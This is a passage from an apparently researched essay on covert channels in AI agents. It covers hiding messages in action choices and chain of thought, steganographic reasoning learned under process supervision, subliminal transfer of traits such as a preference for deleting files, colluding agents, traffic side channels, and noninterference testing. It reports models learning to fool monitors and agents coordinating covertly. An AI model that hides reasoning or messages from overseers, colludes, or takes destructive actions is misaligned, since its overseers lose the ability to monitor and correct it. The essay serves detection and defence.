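They also had a language model replace the recorded actions with plausible alternatives. This erased AgentMark's number and TRACE's mark in the choices but didn't change the count of entries. When they deleted observations instead, the count became unreliable at about 50% deletion, while the mark in the choices was still detectable at 70%. An overseer who rewrites every record into a standard form could therefore still leave a signal in the number of records. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a different feature,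 the pattern of transitions from one action to the next.

In AgentMark and TRACE, the agent's software makes the marked choice, and the model only supplies the probabilities. The results show that the choices can carry a message, but not whether a model could encode one by itself.

### Hidden messages on request

In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) tested 28 models from six families on a simple version of this task. Each model had to answer a harmless question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast, while hiding a sequence of digits in its answer. The prompt supplied the code, but the model had to work out the sequence. Karpov switched off the models' separate reasoning where possible, so that they couldn't prepare the answer there first.

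Most models did badly. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, hid a four-digit sequence perfectly in 54% of trials and got 92% of the individual numbers right. Chance would produce a perfect four-digit sequence about once in 100,000 attempts. Opus 4.5's rate of perfect sequences was the same at eight digits but fell to zero at sixteen. Average accuracy over all lengths rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5. GPT-5 models often refused, and in 6 of 644 trials GPT-5.2 refused and then partly complied.

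Karpov also asked models to solve a hidden arithmetic or mathematics problem while answering the open question. None produced working hidden reasoning in 83 trials. This evidence is limited because the trials used Gemini, GPT and Grok models but not Opus 4.5, which had done best at hiding digits. A later version of *NEST* extends the evaluation to 34 models and explains that the task is hard because the model has to compute an intermediate result while fitting it into a coherent answer to something else.

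Leaking a fact can be much easier than doing hidden mathematics. The assistant in the takeover example already knows the answer, so it only has to make one choice that the contractor can interpret. Failure at hidden mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a model couldn't reveal a fact, and models have improved since Karpov's tests.

A related test is whether models can reason in cipher, which a reader can see but not easily understand. Guo (2026) found in *All Code, No Thought* that even frontier models struggled with lesser-known ciphers, although they reasoned accurately in the very common rot13. Models did better with ciphers that appear more often in the training text, and further training improved their performance only slowly. Models with tools face fewer limits. Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) report in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*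 that such models have built working steganographic schemes from published research, but that separate agents rarely settled on fully compatible ones without prior agreement.

### Encoded reasoning under training pressure

The models in all of these experiments were asked to hide a message, but training might also lead a model to do so without being asked. Many models write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can monitor these steps for signs of bad intentions, and may also be tempted to penalise worrying passages during training. That would be a form of process supervision, which rewards or penalises the steps of a solution as well as its result.

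*Large Language Models Can Learn and Generalize Steganographic Chain-of-Thought Under Process Supervision* reports that models penalized for using particular strings of text learned to substitute other strings without changing how they performed the task. When the penalized strings belonged to a broader class, the models developed a code for the whole class and applied it to members they had not seen in training.

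The penalty works like an overseer's record in that it distinguishes forbidden words from permitted ones but treats all permitted words alike. If the model needs the information in a forbidden word to reach the right answer, the task reward favours any permitted substitute that carries the same information.

A model can establish a code with itself in its chain of thought more easily than two parties can establish one with each other. Two parties can get stuck in a babbling equilibrium, where neither has a reason to start using meaningful signals. In a chain of thought, the same model writes and reads the words, and training adjusts both abilities together. But the resulting code conveys nothing to an outside contractor who can't decipher it.

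Even so, the effect was difficult to produce. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, which describes some of the experiments behind the longer paper, reports that a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, learned to encode words that its reasoning depended on. But in most attempts, the model either never tried a useful code, so training had nothing to reinforce, or found a way to fool the monitor instead.

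According to Karpov, Fabien Roger trained Claude 3.7 to use paraphrased reasoning, without such a penalty, and detected no encoded reasoning. Karpov calls this weak evidence, but it fits with the other experiments, which all gave the model a reason to avoid particular words. The risk seems greatest when a developer penalises the visible signs of a behaviour while still rewarding the behaviour itself.

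### Traits that pass without intent

Information can also get into a model's output when nobody wants it there. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call one such effect subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to prefer a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers and used them to fine-tune a "student", meaning that they trained an existing model further. Students of a teacher that preferred owls named the owl as their favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without a preference had no such effect.

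More serious traits passed in the same way. Cloud and colleagues made a version of GPT-4.1 broadly misaligned by training it on insecure code. They then removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls. Students trained instead on filtered solutions to school mathematics problems did so about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for controls.

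In the definition's terms, M is the teacher's trait, and any correctly formatted number is redundant for the filter. The receiver is unusual in that its preferences did not change when Cloud and colleagues put the same data in its prompt instead of training it on the data. Transfer also failed between different base models, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

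They prove a theorem that helps to explain this. A simple case, with squared error as the measure of imitation, gives the idea. Teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher then changes by a small amount Δ. On any input, its output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. One small training step that brings the student's output closer moves its weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

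Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and generally moves towards it, whatever the input is about. If the two start from different weights, they have different matrices J and the argument fails. The theorem covers only one small step, so it doesn't guarantee that a trait will survive ordinary training.

This kind of training is an extremely slow way to send a message. Identifying one of ten equally likely animals takes only 3.3 bits, but replications typically train the student model on thousands of examples. The effect matters because the student acquires a disposition.

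### How robust the transfer is

Later work confirms the effect but suggests it is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. A setting called the rank determines the size of this addition. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

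The effect also depended on the prompt. One model chose the wolf 8.9% of the time before training and 50.4% afterwards when the test used the same standard introduction as the training ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud…"). Without that introduction, the figure was 12.9%. The paper's title is still somewhat too broad, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect without LoRA, in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. OpenAI also doesn't disclose how it fine-tuned the GPT models in their main experiments.

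*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested three small models and found almost no trait transfer in one. In the other two, some traits transferred much more strongly than others. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single steering vector, a fixed direction in the model's internal activity that shifts its behaviour in a particular way.

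A student model can pick up abilities as well as preferences from a teacher model's answers. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered ordinary instructions, and a student trained on those answers got better at counting letters. In the more successful of two set-ups, the student's accuracy rose by 32.5 points to 59.8%. A student from a different model family scored 9.5%, about the same as its control at 9.3%.

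The most relevant experiments on word choice use paraphrases, because their meaning is supposed to stay the same. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested whether paraphrases could transmit five animal preferences. Two were transmitted strongly, two weakly and one not at all. The paraphrases were checked for faithfulness, but not by people, so slight differences in meaning may remain.

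### A preference for deleting things

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, looked for the same effect in tool use. They trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for safe tasks, such as producing a report. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove", and trained students on the rest. They then gave the students ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where they could either delete or archive.

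The students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of this increase was unrelated to the trait, since the rate also rose to 16.4% in students of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks and to 6.9% in students of one trained in the same format to prefer reversible actions. Dang and colleagues attribute this part to the short plans, which taught students to commit to an action immediately.

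In a second environment, the agents could investigate before acting, and their tool calls changed a simulated system. The biased students took a destructive action first in 24.9% of cases, compared with 4.9% for students of the reversible teacher. About a third of the biased students' runs ended with something permanently destroyed. The comparison between the two groups is better evidence that a trait transferred, although results varied greatly between training runs. In the first test, the three runs gave 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%.

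A simple classifier could tell the biased teacher's filtered plans from the reversible teacher's using only the sequence of tools. Its AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.78. AUROC here is the probability that the classifier scores a random plan from the biased teacher higher than a random plan from the reversible teacher, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The choice of harmless tools therefore carried information about a tendency that none of the plans displayed. But Dang and colleagues couldn't establish that the students learned the trait from this sequence. The biased teacher's filtered plans used milder tools on average, so a student that only copied them should have become more cautious.

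The filter itself may have been part of the channel. It removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', so the pattern of missing tasks could have carried information. An auditor reading the surviving plans one at a time would find nothing wrong with them. A second language model reviewed them this way and removed one plan out of 1,200, and the average rate of destructive choices did not fall.

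Transfer to a different model family is less certain. A Qwen student of a Llama teacher chose destructive actions first 25.5% of the time, up from 16.2%, but this pair had no matched control. Harmless random tasks produced a larger increase in the Llama student.

### Detection from text and from inside the model

AI agents have already communicated in ways their developers did not approve. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an incident in July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them coordinated an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident makes detecting secret coordination a practical problem, but it doesn't establish that the agents signalled through ordinary-looking choices, since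 an unapproved channel need not be a hidden code.

The Oxford researchers tested detectors on several kinds of collusion. In one test, an agent counts cards at blackjack and uses ordinary table talk to tell a teammate when to raise the bets. The two agree on a new code before each game. A language model that read the conversation could not tell these games from honest ones. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to look for suspicious behaviour, it flagged every game, including all the honest ones.

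The researchers had more success with probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. They trained the probes on a different kind of interaction between agents and combined the results across the group, for example by checking whether a few agents stood apart from the rest. On the blackjack games, the best method for each of four model families had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00.

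Even with AUROCs as high as these, most flagged games could be honest if collusion is rare. If the scores of honest and colluding games follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.99 allows a threshold that catches 95% of colluding games and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If one game in 1,000 involves collusion, more than 98% of the flagged games would then be honest. The figures also come from the method that worked best for each family, but an overseer has to choose a method in advance. The probes were less reliable on other scenarios that differed from the training data.

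Anwar and colleagues also tested their steganographic gap, the difference between how useful a message is to its receiver and how useful it is to a trusted reader. In controlled experiments, the gap varied systematically with the strength of the encoding and the ability of the monitor. Measuring it requires no access to the model's internal activity.

Probes require access to a model's internal activity. Developers have this access for their own models, and so does anyone who runs a model with openly available weights, but a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't. Methods that compare several agents' internal activity also wouldn't work in the ten-file example, because the contractor is a person and the assistant is the only model.

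## Timing and size of requests

An observer who can't read anything an agent sends may still see when it sends each message and how long the message is. In the ten-file example, a technician at the company that carries the traffic between the assistant and the file server would see ten encrypted requests and ten encrypted replies. If the files differ in length, the sizes of the replies reveal the order in which the assistant read them. The gaps between requests may reveal more, such as which file took the assistant longest to process.

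### Why the record leaves out time

Sending a request now and sending it two seconds later are redundant actions for an overseer who doesn't record the difference. The standard model of an agent counts time in steps and doesn't include the number of seconds between them. A designer could add a clock to the state, but then no two runs would end in the same state, and a grader that compares databases would have to ignore the clock. Some overseers measure how long a whole task takes, because slow agents cost money, but the agent can still distribute its pauses in many ways without changing the total.

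Length is easier to record, since anyone who keeps a message also has its length. But a grader that checks only meaning ignores length, and encryption doesn't hide it from outsiders. Language-model services normally encrypt data with a protocol called TLS, and McDonald and Bar Or (2025) explain in *Whisper Leak* that the encrypted data are as long as the original plus a small constant.

Past attacks on language-model services have used the intervals between parts of a response, the response's length, and resources shared between customers. Some techniques for speeding up a model produce predictable words faster than surprising ones, so the gaps between pieces of an answer depend on its content. Translations into different languages need different numbers of tokens, so the total response time can reveal the target language. Some services keep the results of earlier prompts for reuse, so a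 customer who gets an unusually fast answer may infer that someone else recently sent a similar prompt.

### Storage channels and timing channels

Security engineers traditionally divide covert channels into storage channels and timing channels. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (National Computer Security Center, 1993) gives the official US definitions. In a storage channel, one program directly or indirectly writes to a storage location and another directly or indirectly reads it. In a timing channel, one program varies its use of a resource, such as the processor, to change the response time that another program observes. In Lampson's account of the confinement problem, a program that signals by opening or closing a file uses a storage channel, and one that signals by slowing down the machine uses a timing channel.

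The order of entries in the file server's log is a storage channel. The gaps between requests are a timing channel for a contractor who uses a clock to time the requests as they arrive. But if the server logs the time of each request, the contractor can read the same gaps the next day without a clock, and the same behaviour then signals through a storage channel. The National Computer Security Center accepts that there is no fundamental distinction in theory between storage and timing channels, and keeps the division only for consistency with the government's evaluation criteria.

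Wray (1991), in *An analysis of covert timing channels*, argues that some covert channels have aspects of both storage and timing channels. For example, if a disk with a moving arm serves requests according to their position on the disk, one program's request can affect which of another program's requests finishes first. The arm's position is stored, as in a storage channel. The other program learns about it from when its requests finish, as in a timing channel, but needs only their order, not a clock.

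Wray also offered a method for finding every channel with timing characteristics. It complements Richard Kemmerer's older method, the shared resource matrix, which lists the shared items each operation can read or change. Wray argued that the two methods together could find all the channels in a computer system, including those that fit both categories.

The division still has some practical use, because timing is harder to inspect than variables. A reviewer can list the variables in a design and check who can read them, but the National Computer Security Center warned that none of the automated tools of its day could find timing channels. It also warned that auditing these channels would produce masses of unusable data, since they involve normal activity such as using the processor.

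### One request in four time slots

Suppose the assistant sends one request to the file server each day between 9:00 and 9:04, and an observer can tell which of the four minutes it arrives in. If the assistant chooses the minute according to a secret and uses all four equally often, the arrival time carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the observer could distinguish half-minutes and the assistant used all eight equally often, it would carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Doubling the clock's precision adds only one bit per request, whereas a second independent request would double the total.

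Now suppose the network holds back each request at random, with an equal chance of no delay and a delay of exactly one minute. The request can then arrive in any of five minutes. The first and last each have a probability of 1/8, and the three in the middle each have a probability of 1/4, so the arrival time Y has an entropy of 2.25 bits. If the observer already knew the sending time X, the delay would still leave 1 bit of uncertainty. The information is therefore

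I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) = 2.25 − 1 = 1.25 bits

The assistant could also avoid confusion altogether by using only the first and third minutes. A request from the first minute arrives in the first or second, and a request from the third arrives in the third or fourth, so the observer gets 1 bit without errors. Longer delays make the signal weaker but don't eliminate it:

| Random delay, all values equally likely | All four minutes used equally | Only the two best minutes used |
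|---|---|---|
| None | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| 0 or 1 minute | 1.25 bits | 1 bit |
| 0, 1, 2 or 3 minutes | 0.66 bits | 0.75 bits |

In the last row, the assistant conveys more information by using fewer minutes. If it sends requests only in the first or fourth minute, the observer is uncertain only when a request arrives in the fourth, which happens a quarter of the time.

### Topics in encrypted conversations

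Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Each piece travels in an encrypted packet, so someone watching the network can see the size of each packet and the time between packets. McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi could use this information to infer the topic of the conversation.

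Researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to 28 models from various providers. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the packet sizes and the gaps between packets, and tested them on unseen versions of the money laundering question.

Their score summarises precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall, the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. (McDonald and Bar Or write "above 98%" in their summary, but four of the 17 are slightly lower in their detailed results.) Packet sizes were usually more informative than gaps. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave 100.0%, while gaps alone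 gave at most 64.3%.

A real observer would see far more unrelated conversations than relevant ones. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the precision for a case with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about the target topic:

| Model | Tokens per packet | Score | Precision at 5% recall | At 20% recall | At 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
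| OpenAI o1-mini | 1.0 | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini on Microsoft Azure | 1.0 | 93.4% | 100% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 84.0% | 100% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 2.2 | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The 100% precision figures are less certain than they look. For o1-mini, precision drops to 10.5% when the observer tries to catch half of the target conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions (a fifth of the total) would produce exactly this figure, because that rate equals 4.3 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, compared with an average of 0.5 correct detections. A projected precision of 100% therefore probably means that the classifier made no mistakes on a few thousand questions, which is too few to measure an error rate of one in 10,000. *Whisper Leak*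 (2025), Microsoft's own account of the research, also cautions that these figures are projections limited by the volume and diversity of the data.

The unrelated questions covered many subjects, so the test doesn't show that an observer could distinguish a question about money laundering from one about tax fraud. But a determined observer could do better than the researchers did. Accuracy kept improving as they trained on more data from one model, up to 121,111 conversations. They also tested only single questions, whereas a real observer could follow longer conversations or wait for the same person to ask again.

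This side channel can reveal the topic of a user's question to the internet provider without the model intending it. The model's answers to similar questions tend to have similar patterns of word lengths and pauses, and the service preserves those patterns when it transmits the answers. An overseer could read the whole conversation, find a correct and honest answer from a model with no bad intentions, and have no reason to suspect that anyone else had learned the topic.

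### Recognising agents by their traffic

Agents produce more varied traffic than chatbots because they alternate between calling a model and using tools. *ANT* (2026), a dataset of such traffic, divides an agent's work into stages that typically consist of planning, calling a tool and analysing the result. Bursts of traffic appear near the start of each stage, and stages with different goals produce different patterns. An observer may therefore learn roughly what an agent is doing as well as what its user asked.

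*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes how this could reveal facts about the user. Someone whose traffic matches that of an agent for diagnosing diseases is probably a doctor, for example. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), the method from that study, AgentPrint, identified which agent had produced a sample of traffic with an F1 score of 0.866. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and 1 is perfect.)

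*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) covers three tasks: identifying the model behind a service, the category of a prompt, and the task a group of agents is working on. *Detecting Shadow AI* gives its balanced accuracy for identifying models as 97.7%. Balanced accuracy gives each model equal weight, however often it is used. The benchmark also varied the wording of prompts, the randomness of the models' answers, the number of candidates, and the share of traffic the observer could see.

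Neither figure gives the rate of false alarms on an ordinary network, where most traffic may have nothing to do with agents. The benchmark paper also notes that earlier work on recognising websites from encrypted traffic faced changing network conditions and adaptive defences, so laboratory results may not carry over directly.

The same leak can help an overseer. *ANT* and *Detecting Shadow AI* both deal with companies that want to know when employees use agents without permission. A company can look for such agents in traffic patterns without reading what employees write. But those patterns may also reveal an agent's activity to the internet provider.

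### Padding, batching and extra packets

A service can disguise packet sizes by padding, which means adding meaningless data. It can also send tokens in batches, so that an observer sees fewer and less detailed measurements, or insert fake packets among the real ones. McDonald and Bar Or measured how much each remedy helped on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect:

| Remedy | Service | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
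|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Microsoft Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data to send |
| Batches of five tokens | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Fake packets | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

In this simulation, sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk for the other models. However, Qwen2.5 Plus already sent more than four tokens at a time and still scored 99.1%, so each service needs its own test. When the classifier used only packet sizes, fake packets lowered the score for xAI's Grok 3 Mini from 90.0% to 72.1% but made almost no difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

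McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI addressed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add a field of random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, and Mistral does something similar. Other providers declined to make changes or didn't reply. The main results all predate these fixes.

Microsoft considers the attack no longer a practical risk after its fix. A score of 92.9% can be consistent with that view, because precision can be very poor at scores in this range when the topic is rare. In the earlier test, GPT-4o mini on Azure scored 93.4%, yet at a recall of 20%, only 1.5% of the flagged conversations would have been about money laundering. An observer with a shorter list of suspects would get higher precision.

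*NetEcho* (2025) is more pessimistic, finding existing defences ineffective in seven common settings and reporting an average success rate of 95% at recovering both prompts and answers. Recovering text is harder than recognising one topic, so this figure isn't directly comparable with McDonald and Bar Or's scores. It is still a reason not to treat a lower score against one classifier as proof of safety, because another attacker may learn more from the same traffic.

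Padding every message to the same size is a stronger remedy than random padding. The size then doesn't depend on the content, so even a better classifier can't extract anything from it. But if replies average 10 kilobytes and the longest is 100, uniform padding multiplies the traffic by ten. A service could use a few standard sizes instead, but with four sizes, the choice of size could still carry up to 2 bits per message.

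### Random delay and a fixed pace

Random delay has the same weakness as random padding. The arrival time is the sending time plus a delay, so a request sent later still tends to arrive later. An observer can also average out the random delay over many requests. Suppose the assistant pauses half a second longer than usual once the company has accepted the takeover offer, and the network adds a random delay with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. One pause reveals almost nothing. But over 400 pauses with independent delays, the standard deviation of the average falls to 5/√400 = 0.25 seconds, and an observer who knows the normal average could begin to notice the difference.

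Engineers met a similar problem with shared hardware around 1990. Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* examines a computer whose processors share a connection to memory, called a bus. Heavy use by one processor slows the others, so a program can send information by varying its use of the bus. This channel could carry more than 1,000 bits per second. Hu developed a countermeasure called fuzzy time, which reduces the accuracy of every clock a program can read. In the system that used it, programs received clock ticks at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds.

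Hu reported that less than ten bits per second remained. Gray objected that this figure came from building an attack and measuring its speed, which showed only a minimum capacity, since a better attack might be faster. Calculating the true capacity seemed intractable because even a tenth of a second allowed 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of bus use. Trostle (1993) later analysed a model of a system with fuzzy time and the same average interval, and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second, though not necessarily through the bus.

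Fuzzy time has other drawbacks. Programs that need accurate clocks may not work, requests and replies have to wait for the next tick, and the system uses many random numbers. Gray proposed switching the bus at random between an ordinary mode and a secure one. This method allows accurate clocks, can close the channel completely, and lets designers calculate exactly how much capacity remains for a given loss of performance. The National Computer Security Center similarly noted that adding noise reduces the capacity of most timing channels, while giving each security level its own share of time on a resource can eliminate a channel. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, agents in separate virtual machines (simulated computers) exchanged test secrets through the hardware that those machines shared.

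Releasing messages at a fixed pace is the equivalent of giving out separate shares of time. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a program that checks everything an agent sends out. The program can add a random delay to each message, which adds little overhead but only reduces how much information the timing can carry. It can also hold messages in a queue and release them on a fixed schedule, so that the intervals no longer depend on when the agent produced them.

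Suppose the program releases exactly one message per minute, so every gap is one minute long whatever the agent knows or does. If Y is the series of gaps and M is the secret, then Y is constant and I(M; Y) = 0. Repeating the process or analyzing the gaps better therefore reveals nothing about M.

The schedule has to continue when the agent has nothing to send. If the program skips a minute when the queue is empty, the gaps between messages again vary in whole minutes, and the observer can get information from them, as in the example with four time slots. The program must therefore send filler messages that look like real ones from outside, including in size. The schedule also delays real messages. A message that becomes ready at a random moment waits 30 seconds on average even if the queue is empty, and ten file reads take about ten minutes. An assistant that reads ten files a day would need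 1,430 filler messages a day to keep the schedule running around the clock.

This works against the technician who sees only encrypted traffic, but less well against the contractor who runs the file server. The server has to decrypt the requests to answer them, so the contractor can tell real requests from filler and see which minutes the assistant used. The contractor can still see which file the assistant opened first.

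## Testing whether a secret influences behaviour

The contractor can learn about the takeover offer from which file the assistant opened first only if the assistant might have opened a different one had the company declined the offer. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced a related formal requirement called noninterference. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, one part of a system is noninterfering with another if none of its actions can influence what the other sees afterwards.

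### Noninterference when the agent makes random choices

The original definition was for deterministic systems. A language model usually picks its words at random, so an assistant may read the files in a different order each time even if nothing else changes. The requirement therefore has to apply to probabilities. Let x be everything the agent's behaviour may depend on, here the instructions and the ten files. With M for the secret and Y for the receiver's view, as before, probabilistic noninterference requires

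P(Y = y | x, m) = P(Y = y | x, m′)

for every possible view y and every pair of secrets m and m′. A contractor who knows x then learns nothing about the takeover from the log. An assistant that reads the files alphabetically meets this requirement, and so does one that shuffles them.

Comparing probabilities is stricter than asking what the receiver can rule out. *Violet* (2026), a logical framework for proving that programs keep secrets, starts from David Sutherland's idea of nondeducibility, which requires that nobody can deduce anything about the secret from the visible outputs. The assistant described earlier opens the contracts first more often if the company accepted. It satisfies nondeducibility because either order is possible with either answer, even though every task gives the contractor a weak hint.

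McLean argues in *Security Models and Information Flow* that nondeducibility is about the sharing of information, not its flow. For example, the assistant might always open recently edited files first, and the company might edit its contracts whenever it accepts an offer. The order in which the assistant opens files would then correlate with the company's answer, even if the assistant had never heard of the takeover. Someone who only collected logs from ordinary days could mistake this correlation for a leak from the conversation, but holding x fixed avoids the mistake.

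### Swapping the secret

To apply the definition, a tester prepares two copies of the earlier conversation that differ only in whether the company accepted or declined the offer. The files, instructions and model version stay the same. The tester then runs the assistant many times with each copy and compares the order in which it reads the files.

One run with each copy isn't enough, because an agent may act differently from run to run. *ChainFuzzer* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities in agents, notes that the exact sequence of tool calls can vary even under similar inputs. If the assistant opens the contracts first in 50% of runs with one answer and 60% with the other, the tester needs about 390 runs with each answer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

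The tester also can't estimate the probabilities of all 3,628,800 orders, so they have to choose a feature to compare, such as which file came first. A more flexible method is to train a classifier to predict the answer from the log and then test it on new logs. If it does reliably better than chance, the order depends on the secret. If it doesn't, the classifier may have missed the pattern, as observers of the bridge players did until Mevius thought to look at the angle of the cards.

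### Why one log cannot settle the question

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved a general limit on what a monitor can enforce by watching a program and stopping it before it breaks a rule. Firewalls and most protections in operating systems work this way. Such a monitor sees only one run, so the rule it enforces must have the form

P(Π) is true exactly when p(σ) is true for every run σ in Π

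Here Π is the set of runs the system can produce, and p is a test the monitor applies to a single run. The monitor can't allow a bad step on the chance that a later one will make up for it, and it has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Schneider showed that every rule a monitor can enforce is therefore a safety property, a requirement that some specific bad thing never happens, such as "never delete a backup."

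Noninterference is not a safety property. Suppose a company has either accepted or declined an offer, and an assistant that knows the answer can open the contracts either first or last. If the assistant chooses the order by tossing a fair coin, all four combinations of answer and order can occur, and the order reveals nothing. If it always opens the contracts first when the company accepted and last when it declined, only two combinations can occur, and the order always reveals the answer. But the coin-tossing assistant could have produced either of those two runs, so a monitor that accepts all of its runs must accept them too.

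This example also shows that forbidding some runs can create a leak. The same problem arises in software development, where programmers start from a loose specification and gradually fill in the details. The tutorial *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* points out that this process tends not to preserve security properties. A specification that allows any reading order permits an assistant that shuffles the files, but also one that chooses the order according to the takeover.

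*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) provides a theory for requirements of this kind. An ordinary property is a set of runs, so each run either satisfies it or doesn't. A hyperproperty is a set of such sets, so it can impose a requirement on all of a system's possible runs taken together. For a deterministic system, two runs with the same permitted inputs but different secrets disprove noninterference if the receiver sees a difference between them. Verification tools can check such pairs by combining two copies of a program into one, a method called self-composition. An experiment that swaps the secret and keeps the permitted inputs fixed makes the same comparison.

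A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule. Schneider's example is a rule against sending any message after reading a file, which a monitor can enforce by remembering only whether the program has read a file. The Model Context Protocol maintainers mention a similar rule for agents, which blocks tools that deal with outside parties in any session that has accessed private data. Schneider warns that a stricter rule may also forbid harmless runs, and in the extreme case it forbids all runs, which makes the system secure but useless.

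### Replaying the same random numbers

The ordinary swap test fails if the assistant and the contractor share a secret key and use the methods described earlier for preserving an agent's usual probabilities. The assistant then satisfies the noninterference equation, so comparing more runs doesn't help the tester.

The equation averages over the key, however, and a tester who can rerun the assistant exactly doesn't have to. Let r stand for the key and all the other random numbers the assistant uses. Its behaviour is then a function g(x, m, r), and the tester can check whether

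g(x, m, r) = g(x, m′, r)

Suppose the assistant has two equally likely orders and uses a secret coin toss to decide which one means "accepted". If the tester keeps the result of the toss fixed and swaps the answer, the order changes every time. One pair of runs is therefore enough to show that the order depends on the answer, even if the tester doesn't know the code.

Replaying also makes ordinary habits easier to find. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and opens the contracts first if the number is below the probability the model gave that choice. If this probability is 0.5 with one answer and 0.6 with the other, the two runs differ only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens in 10% of pairs. The following table gives the number of runs needed for at least an 80% chance of finding a dependence:

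| How often the contracts come first, if the offer was declined / accepted | Runs with each answer, new random numbers | Pairs of runs, same random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 90% | about 20 | 4 |
| 50% / 60% | about 390 | 16 |
| 50% / 51% | about 39,000 | 161 |
| 50% / 50%, with the secret coin | no number is enough | 1 |

A difference between two replayed runs isn't always a leak. The word "accepted" might lead the model to write a longer note to itself and use up more random numbers. Every later choice would then use different numbers, so the order could change even though the probability of each order did not. Only someone who knew the random numbers could learn anything from the change. Giving each decision its own supply of random numbers avoids most of these false alarms.

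To use this method, the tester must be able to restore everything the assistant used, including its memory, the replies from its tools and any key it reads from elsewhere. The tester must also be able to verify that the software really used the random numbers it reported. Customers who rent a model over the internet usually can't meet these conditions. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) fixed a seed for the choice of documents in its experiments, but notes that the hosted model's choice of words was still not deterministic. A developer who runs the model on its own computers has a better chance of meeting the conditions.

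The result also covers only the secrets the tester tried. An assistant that behaves identically for "accepted" and "declined" might still reveal the price.

### Flows that have to be permitted

The hardest objection to noninterference is that much useful work must depend on private data. If a user asks an assistant to book a meeting room whenever someone emails to request a meeting, each booking gives the booking system some information about the emails, so strict noninterference would forbid the booking.

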